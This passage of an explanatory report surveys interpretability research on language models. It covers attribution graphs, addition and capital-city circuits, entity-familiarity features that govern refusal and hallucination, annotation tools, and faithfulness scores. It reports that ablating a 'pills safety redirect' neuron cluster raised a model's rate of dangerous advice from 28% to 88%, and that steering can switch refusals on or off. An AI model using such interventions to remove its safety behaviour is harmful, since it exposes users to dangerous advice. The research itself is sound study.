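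Lindsey and colleagues find evidence of both a two-step path and a shortcut that runs alongside it. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. Separately, "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. So the original model handles the place and the type of answer separately, as the graph suggests.

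Another experiment tested the middle step more directly. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression results, because many kinds of damage could make a model stop answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. Similar swaps worked for other places, although places other than U.S. states needed stronger activation.

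### 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku working out the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On the size path, features for the numbers' approximate sizes lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit path, features for the numbers' last digits lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

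Anthropic's researchers call the "6 plus 9" feature a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorized addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs this step. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs, so the two numbers $a$ and $b$ contribute to it separately:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$$

Suppose a feature tried to detect directly that a sum is 5. It would have to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, and inactive for 1+3 and 2+4. However,

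$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four terms. If both values on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. A feature can therefore detect a particular pair of digits in one step, but not every pair with a given sum. Later features have to combine the pairs.

The interventions confirmed that the two paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for a last digit weakened the whole exact path but left the features for "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect.

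The wrong answers are harder to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the answer and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into such numbers.

Better evidence for the lookup feature comes from a prompt that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

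### What addition revealed about labels

Addition is unusual because researchers can check a feature's label completely. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Anthropic's researchers ran all of them and plotted when each feature was active. The plots showed that several of the labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong.

For example, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what came after it in the texts. They had also struggled to tell more precise rough-size features from less precise ones. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the data.

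An intervention would not necessarily catch such a mistake, because suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature should disturb the final 5 in 95 under either label. Telling the labels apart requires a problem like 37+58, which also equals 95. A "sum ends in 5" feature would be active there, but a "6 plus 9" feature would not.

In most domains, nobody can list all the relevant inputs or even define the candidate labels exactly. Anthropic's researchers expect their labels to be worse for refusal, which has dozens of subtle variations. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features that do different jobs at different depths in the model. "Unknown entity" features are central to the next section, on how a model decides whether to answer.

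### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Medical diagnosis is one of these fuzzier domains. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

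Features for preeclampsia are active even though the word does not appear in the prompt. The pregnancy features contribute most to them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn promote features for further symptoms. The graph also contains weaker candidate diagnoses, mainly gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off. The model's most likely suggestion was then to ask about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The experiment confirmed that the suggested question depended on the preeclampsia features. The result also fits the graph, which suggests that the model had a second diagnosis available, but a single changed answer is weak evidence for that.

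The label is less certain. The preeclampsia supernode combines features that respond to the word, to the condition's symptoms, or to any discussion of the condition. The result would look much the same if some of these features only tracked symptoms that often occur together in medical texts.

Another case from Lindsey and colleagues shows how quickly this kind of reading becomes difficult. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. But the features for the blockage received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses at all.

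### Open tools

By June 2025, people outside Anthropic could make and test such graphs. Anthropic had released the *circuit-tracer* library and a graph viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. A user types a prompt, clicks on a node, and sees its strongest connections and the texts that activate it. They can then label nodes and group them into supernodes. Hanna and colleagues made the page's link store the finished circuit, so that others can inspect the same groups or extract them for an experiment.

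For Gemma 2 2B, users can also change features on the website without writing code. In the *circuit-tracer* library, an intervention specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and its new activation. By default, other features within the chosen layer range can change in response, whereas Anthropic's case studies hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed. Suppressing the same features may therefore give different results under the two methods.

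Neuronpedia also offers automatic labels. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a labelling method that considers the tokens a feature promotes, which makes it better at recognizing "say X" features. Grouping features was harder to automate. Anthropic's researchers tried several clustering methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

### Automatic annotation

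Two systems from 2026 automate the grouping as well. In April, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, presented a pipeline that groups units by what they do in the graph. It can work with different units, but they used the model's own neurons. For each neuron and prompt, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely output. Two neurons belong together if they are similar in both respects. If $a$ is the similarity of their inputs and $b$ that of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is the harmonic mean:

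$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, $S$ is only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. The low score keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions. The pipeline averages $S$ over many prompts, clusters the neurons and uses language models to describe each cluster.

To score a description, the pipeline has another model use it to predict the cluster's measured inputs and outputs. On eight hand-picked groups, the automatic descriptions predicted inputs about as well as an expert's (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and outputs better (0.81 against 0.65). However, the pipeline kept the best of 20 attempts, which gives the automatic descriptions an advantage.

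On the Dallas question, ADAG found a similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster for the first token of a capital's name removed the last step, so the model gave the intermediate answer, "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%.

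Arora and colleagues also tried a case without a known circuit, a prompt that got the same model to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of their runs. Switching off 13 neurons in a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, although about a fifth of the responses were then incoherent.

The other system, which Patel and colleagues published in August, is simpler. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature from five texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, without any information about how the features are connected. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. (Patel and colleagues also mention a method by Birardi and Paulo, which groups features by how they respond to a set of generated prompts related to the original.)

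Patel and colleagues tested their system on 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, half with a U.S. state as the middle step and half with a country. The system found a supernode for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the system missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph did not contain them. Switching off the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

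Addition gave a very different result. On about 200 addition problems, the system produced 1,885 supernodes, and only 12 had names that described a step of arithmetic. Most had names like "digit 4" or "plus signs". Yet when another language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a given supernode, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The features in a group can therefore clearly belong together without explaining how the model does the arithmetic. This limits what we can conclude from the system matching or beating human annotators on the same kind of test.

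Because annotation takes few resources, researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that follows "the North", and the model under study continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the prompt did not mention water.

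### Which models have researchers traced?

Outsiders can trace only models whose weights are public, and most work uses small models. The table lists models with published graphs or ready-made transcoders.

| Model | Developer | Units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | Cross-layer transcoders |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders |
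| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | Neurons |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Alibaba | Per-layer transcoders |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | Cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Google | Per-layer transcoders |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | Neurons |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Cross-layer transcoders |

The GPT-2 entry comes from Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which tests the method on a task with a known circuit. The Gemma 3 transcoders are part of a Google DeepMind release that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce the release. Even with the transcoders available, tracing a larger model can take a lot of computing resources. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests reducing this by using transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000.

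All of these models are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model even then. Today's leading models often work through long tasks as agents, while an attribution graph usually explains a single output token. A response of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs. Annotating them at 5 to 60 cents each would cost $50 to $600, and someone would still have to decide which ones to test.

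## What decides whether a model answers or says it does not know?

When someone asks a language model about a person it has learned nothing about, the model can make up an answer or decline to give one. In the few models researchers have examined closely, the outcome depends partly on whether the model recognizes the name. Some made-up answers seem to occur because the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question.

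### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish entities a model knows from entities it doesn't. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. For each entity, they asked the model for several facts, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. These labels are rough, since a model can guess the country of a city that was not in its training data.

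Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of these models. Ferrando's team ran them on the last token of each name and recorded how often each feature was active. A feature's score as a "known entity" feature is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. The score for "unknown entity" features reverses the subtraction. To avoid picking a feature that works only for, say, films, the team took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

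The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film "12 Angry Men". The "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", on "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

On ordinary web text, the correlation between the features' activations and the probability of the token was below 0.07 in all three models. This suggests that the features do not just track how predictable the words are, which was a concern because the next word of a famous title is easy to guess. Results were more mixed on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% of these songs and the "known" feature on 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but nearly half of the songs did not activate the "unknown" feature.

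### Making a model refuse, or stop refusing

The next experiments used the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline a question for lack of information. Ferrando and colleagues changed the features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream $x$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Researchers amplified the "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, amplifying the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types of entity. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declines to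 answer questions about.

To test whether the model normally relies on the "unknown" feature, the team edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write anything in that feature's direction. For a direction of length 1, the edit is

$$W' = (I - dd^{\top})\,W$$

Refusals fell sharply, so the direction does seem to matter for the model's ordinary refusals.

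The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream. In one example from the paper, Gemma 2 2B was asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't know, was born. Without steering, it invented a birthplace, Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such personal details. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and by 1,100 the output was garbled. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where amplifying the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals.

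### Why features from the base model work in the chat model

The autoencoders for Gemma 2 were trained on the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant or to decline questions. Yet the features found there control refusals in the chat model.

The likely explanation is that the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training then connected this distinction to refusing. The distinction should also help a model predict text, which would explain why the base model had learned it. Gemma 2's developers report that, to reduce hallucination, they included training examples that encourage refusals. Such examples could teach a model when to refuse much more easily if it already had a feature that tracked familiarity. The evidence for this account is indirect, because the experiments compare the two models' features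 and behavior but do not follow the connection as it forms during training.

### Looking up less about an unknown name

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. As the first section described, attention heads in later layers extract facts from the last token of the subject. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two teams he has played for. Ferrando and colleagues found that heads like this one attend more to the names of known entities than unknown ones.

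Amplifying the "unknown" feature lowered this attention, even for entities the model knew, and amplifying the "known" feature raised it. The team compared each effect with that of ten randomly chosen features. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The "unknown" feature lowered it significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B.

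An "unknown" feature may therefore both promote a refusal and hinder the lookup that would produce an answer. An attribution graph could show the first effect but not the second, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

The features had much less effect on the models' answers about their own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" even for entities it didn't know, and steering shifted its answer only a little.

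### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Do I Know This Entity?* identified the features but did not establish how they connect to each other and to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku using Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model.

When the model only has to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "pickleball". This is a reasonable continuation because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asks the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. The researchers built a graph for the first token of this apology.

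In that graph, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, as they would for any athlete. But a second path, centered on a group of "can't answer" features, outweighs them and leads to the apology. In other texts, these features are active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to respond.

The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant. Refusal is therefore on by default, before the model processes the specific question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because they receive input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names.

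The model answers only when something switches this default off. The researchers tested this idea by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answers with "Basketball". The features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Some of the "can't answer" features are inactive on this prompt, and the others are weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Once the refusal is suppressed, the paths that promote "basketball" determine the output.

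Interventions on these features supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. If unfamiliarity matters as much as the diagram suggests, activating these features strongly enough should cause a refusal, as it did for the well-known player in Gemma 2 2B. The result is still compatible with the diagram, because the "known answer" features might have suppressed the refusal. But the other interventions also had to be very strong, as in the previous section's case studies,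 which again suggests that the diagram captures only part of the mechanism.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

If recognizing a name switches the refusal off, a model should be most likely to make things up about names it recognizes but knows little about. Lindsey and colleagues found a case that fits this prediction. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

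This is a sensible guess, but we still need to explain why the model made one at all. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. Activating the "known answer" features weakened the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made the model invent a paper. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse to answer.

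The model apparently recognized Karpathy's name, and this was enough to suppress the refusal even though it didn't have a correct title ready. This reading is plausible but rests on a single wrong answer. The intervention can't confirm that the recognition was mistaken, because suppressing the same kind of features also disturbed the correct answer about Jordan. The wrong title also doesn't show that the model knew none of Karpathy's papers, since it may have known one and failed to retrieve it.

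The names "known answer" and "can't answer" also suggest more than the experiments establish. The features may reflect a guess, based on how famous someone is, about whether the model has the particular fact, rather than whether it actually does. Lindsey's team leaves this question open.

A model can recognize a name without being able to answer reliably about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous, obscure and invented Polish entities. Before the models began to answer, a probe on their activations could separate famous from invented names almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 even in the smallest model. But the smallest model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. The grading was strict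 and counted some truncated answers as wrong. A more lenient grader passed 6 of the 42 athletes for the smallest model and 33 for the largest.

A better signal for refusing would depend on the question as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, by comparing questions it answered correctly with ones it answered wrongly. The best feature they found is active on texts about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer begins separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That is clearly better than chance, but far less accurate than the probes that separate famous names from invented ones.

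### The features that an ordinary graph hides

An attribution graph for the answer "Basketball" would not normally show any of this, because it contains only features that are active on the prompt, and the important fact here is that some "can't answer" features are inactive.

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives its input from three sources:

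| Prompt | Assistant dialogue | Unfamiliar name | Known answer or entity | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +3 | +2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Jordan | +3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Karpathy | +3 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For Batkin, the feature is active and has a node in the graph. For Jordan, its activation is zero, so the graph omits both its node and the edge of −6 that explains why it is inactive. Pruning may then remove the "known answer" features too, because it doesn't count a node's inhibition of a feature that isn't in the graph. As the Karpathy row shows, even weakly active "known answer" features can suppress the feature, because they only have to push it below its threshold.

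Researchers can still calculate the missing edges. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions whether or not it exceeds the threshold, so they can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand and see what suppressed it. It is hard to know which feature to add, because tens of millions are inactive on any prompt, nearly all of them for uninteresting reasons.

Anthropic's researchers narrowed the search to a manageable number of features by comparing pairs of prompts. The questions about Batkin and Jordan differ only in the surname, but the model refuses to answer the one about Batkin and answers the one about Jordan. Any feature that is active on only one of the two prompts is a candidate for explaining the difference.

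The drawback is that a researcher has to think of the right pair of prompts. Attribution graphs can reveal steps that nobody had thought to look for, but this advantage is partly lost if the researcher must first guess that a refusal was suppressed. Anthropic's researchers have suggested switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones then become active. This would not require a second prompt, but it would take many more runs of the model.

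### Do other models work the same way?

The closest match in a recent model is a result on Gemma-4-12B from *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026). Brzezinka found a direction for familiarity by taking the model's average activation on questions about famous Polish athletes and subtracting its average on questions about obscure and invented ones. Pushing activations toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly wrecked the text.

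This effect was larger than that of amplifying the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B, but Brzezinka tested the direction only on athletes, and on the same ones used to calculate it. Brzezinka also applied the push at every token of the answer, so the experiment shows how the direction can affect a whole response but does not show how much the model's own familiarity signal contributes before the answer begins.

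Even in this model, whether it answers must depend on more than familiarity. Without steering, it refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% when asked about cities. Presumably its training made it cautious about biographical questions in particular.

Qwen3-14B and two models adapted to Polish, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, each gave 1,600 answers about real and invented entities without refusing once. Yet probes on their activations separated the real entities from the invented ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. These models have information that could trigger a refusal, but nothing seems to connect it to one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognize names, describes similar "fluent hallucinators" that always produce a confident biography, alongside models that often refuse.

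Qwen3-1.7B may answer by default unless something triggers a refusal, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, of which it answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions mention a year, so the trigger seems to be the date rather than an unfamiliar name. Kazei found a feature that produces the usual opening of a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff"), but none that marks a wrong answer.

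The behavior supports this reading better than the search for features does. The autoencoder covered only the last layer and captured about half of the variation there. The "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were clearest in the middle layers, so the search could have missed a similar circuit in Qwen. A different method, described in a later section, looks at individual neurons across all layers and finds some that predict hallucinated answers. Kazei also places Llama 3.2 3B with the models that refuse by default, because it refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Such a circuit would produce a high refusal rate, but so could other mechanisms.

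Kazei's steering experiments also show that a refusal direction may control little more than how a response opens, while what follows depends mostly on whether the model has the fact. A strong push toward refusal made 97% of the wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Pushing away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct.

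### A feature that detects but does not control

One result seems to conflict directly with the steering experiments in Gemma 2 2B. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of that model questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. An autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50-fold did not change how often the model refused.

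The difference may come from where they intervened. Their feature is in layer 22 of 26. In the earlier study, the "unknown" feature affected heads that extract facts, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. A change in layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads. If this explanation is right, both results can be correct. The model uses the distinction between known and unknown names in its middle layers, and a probe can still read it in layer 22, where the model mostly no longer uses it.

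Galeone and colleagues offer a more general explanation. In four models, they calculated one direction for detecting invented entities and another for producing refusals, and found the two nearly perpendicular, with cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 (a cosine of 1 would mean they coincide). They interpret the small but consistent overlap as a lasting property of how models represent uncertainty.

The numbers are weak evidence for that. Both directions come from short lists of typical opening words, and the lists overlap. "I" counts in favor of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favor of one and against the other. If the vectors for different words were equally long and perpendicular, these three words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The consistency across models may therefore come largely from using the same words each time. The failed amplification is more informative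 because it doesn't depend on the word lists.

### A direction for making things up

These experiments concern whether a model recognizes a name. Other work treats hallucination as a trait that a model can show to a greater or lesser degree. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to such traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control how a model's personality shifts when developers train it further on narrow data.

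To make a persona vector, researchers instruct a model to show the trait in one set of responses and to avoid it in another. They then average the activations over each set and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested the method on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. Both models showed little of the "hallucinating" trait by default, but it was among the traits that steering raised the most.

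This result is compatible with Kazei's failure to find a feature for wrong answers, because the two studies compare different things. A persona vector separates responses where the model follows an instruction to make things up from responses where it follows an instruction not to. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such instruction when it credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write. To connect the two lines of work, researchers would have to measure the hallucination vector on errors like that one and check whether suppressing the vector brings back the refusal.

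## How faithfully does a graph describe the model?

The account of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from graphs of a replacement model, so it matters how closely that model resembles Claude. A replacement model can produce a different output from the original. It can also produce the same output only because error terms, rather than features, account for much of the computation. Or it can rely almost entirely on features but reach the output through different steps from the original. Researchers test for each problem separately, and a good result on one test doesn't guarantee good results on the others.

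### Does the replacement model give the same output?

Without error terms, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books. To exclude trivial tokens, they kept only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. But the test also left out every token that the original got wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the replacement model reproduces mistakes, including hallucinations.

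Other studies report much higher agreement. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The two figures are not comparable, because the model, transcoders and prompts were different. The study concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement model could predict the same token while missing the circuit.

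Researchers also measure how well the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates the MLP layers. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with an average of 88 active features per token. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was used in the case studies of refusal and hallucination, was less accurate. Its error was 21.7%, even though it used more features per token (235).

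A replacement model that reconstructs MLP outputs more accurately does not always make predictions closer to the original model's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a cruder replacement for Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active MLP neurons and training a linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions stayed closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently makes little difference to the model's behavior.

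Even a close match between internal vectors can be misleading. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to imitate the changes that reasoning training makes to a model's MLP layers. The transcoders' training included a "bridging loss", which keeps the model's predictions accurate when transcoders replace only some of the layers. Without this loss, the internal vectors still matched well, but partly replaced models predicted much less accurately, presumably because the transcoders had come to depend on each other's errors.

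The low agreement without error terms suggests that these terms may account for much of the output in attribution graphs. It doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong, because the error terms correct the output in each one.

### How much of the computation passes through features?

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's faithfulness with two scores between 0 and 1, both based on the influence calculation from the section on building graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. It is 0.80 for the toy graph in that section.

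The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. It takes the share of these inputs that does not come from error nodes and averages it over all nodes with inputs, giving more weight to influential ones:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, with the output itself counted as 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error nodes. In the toy graph, that share is 1/6 for F1, 0 for F2 and 0.10 for the output, so the score is

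$$\frac{0.60 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.75 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.90}{0.60 + 0.75 + 1} \approx 0.91$$

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because it counts a path that starts at an error node entirely as error, even if the path then passes through many features. The completeness score penalizes only the step where the error enters.

This makes a large difference when comparing types of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

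| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs explain nearly the same share of each node's inputs, but the cross-layer graph explains a much larger share of the complete paths from input to output. One likely reason is that its paths are shorter, so errors can enter at fewer steps. In the graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If every step preserved a share equal to the completeness score, 2.3 steps would preserve $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and 3.7 steps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These values are close to the actual replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

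The advantage of CLTs may be smaller elsewhere. In a joint replication by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. Training the whole replacement model further brought its outputs closer to the original model's but didn't improve the score either. Optimizing for accurate reconstruction or matching outputs therefore doesn't necessarily produce better graphs.

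Pruning lowers the scores, because the removed nodes count as error. For the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 137 barely reduces its measured faithfulness, while cutting it from 55 to 27 reduces it by 0.12. At the default setting, about 30% of the input to the important nodes is already missing. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best way to get a small graph is to combine pruning with sparse training. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

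A feature counts toward both scores whether or not anyone can interpret it. As Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, a replacement that includes every MLP neuron has a perfect replacement score of 1, but its graph would be unreadable. The scores also cannot show that the original model takes the same steps, because they are calculated entirely within the local replacement model.

### Does the original model respond as the graph predicts?

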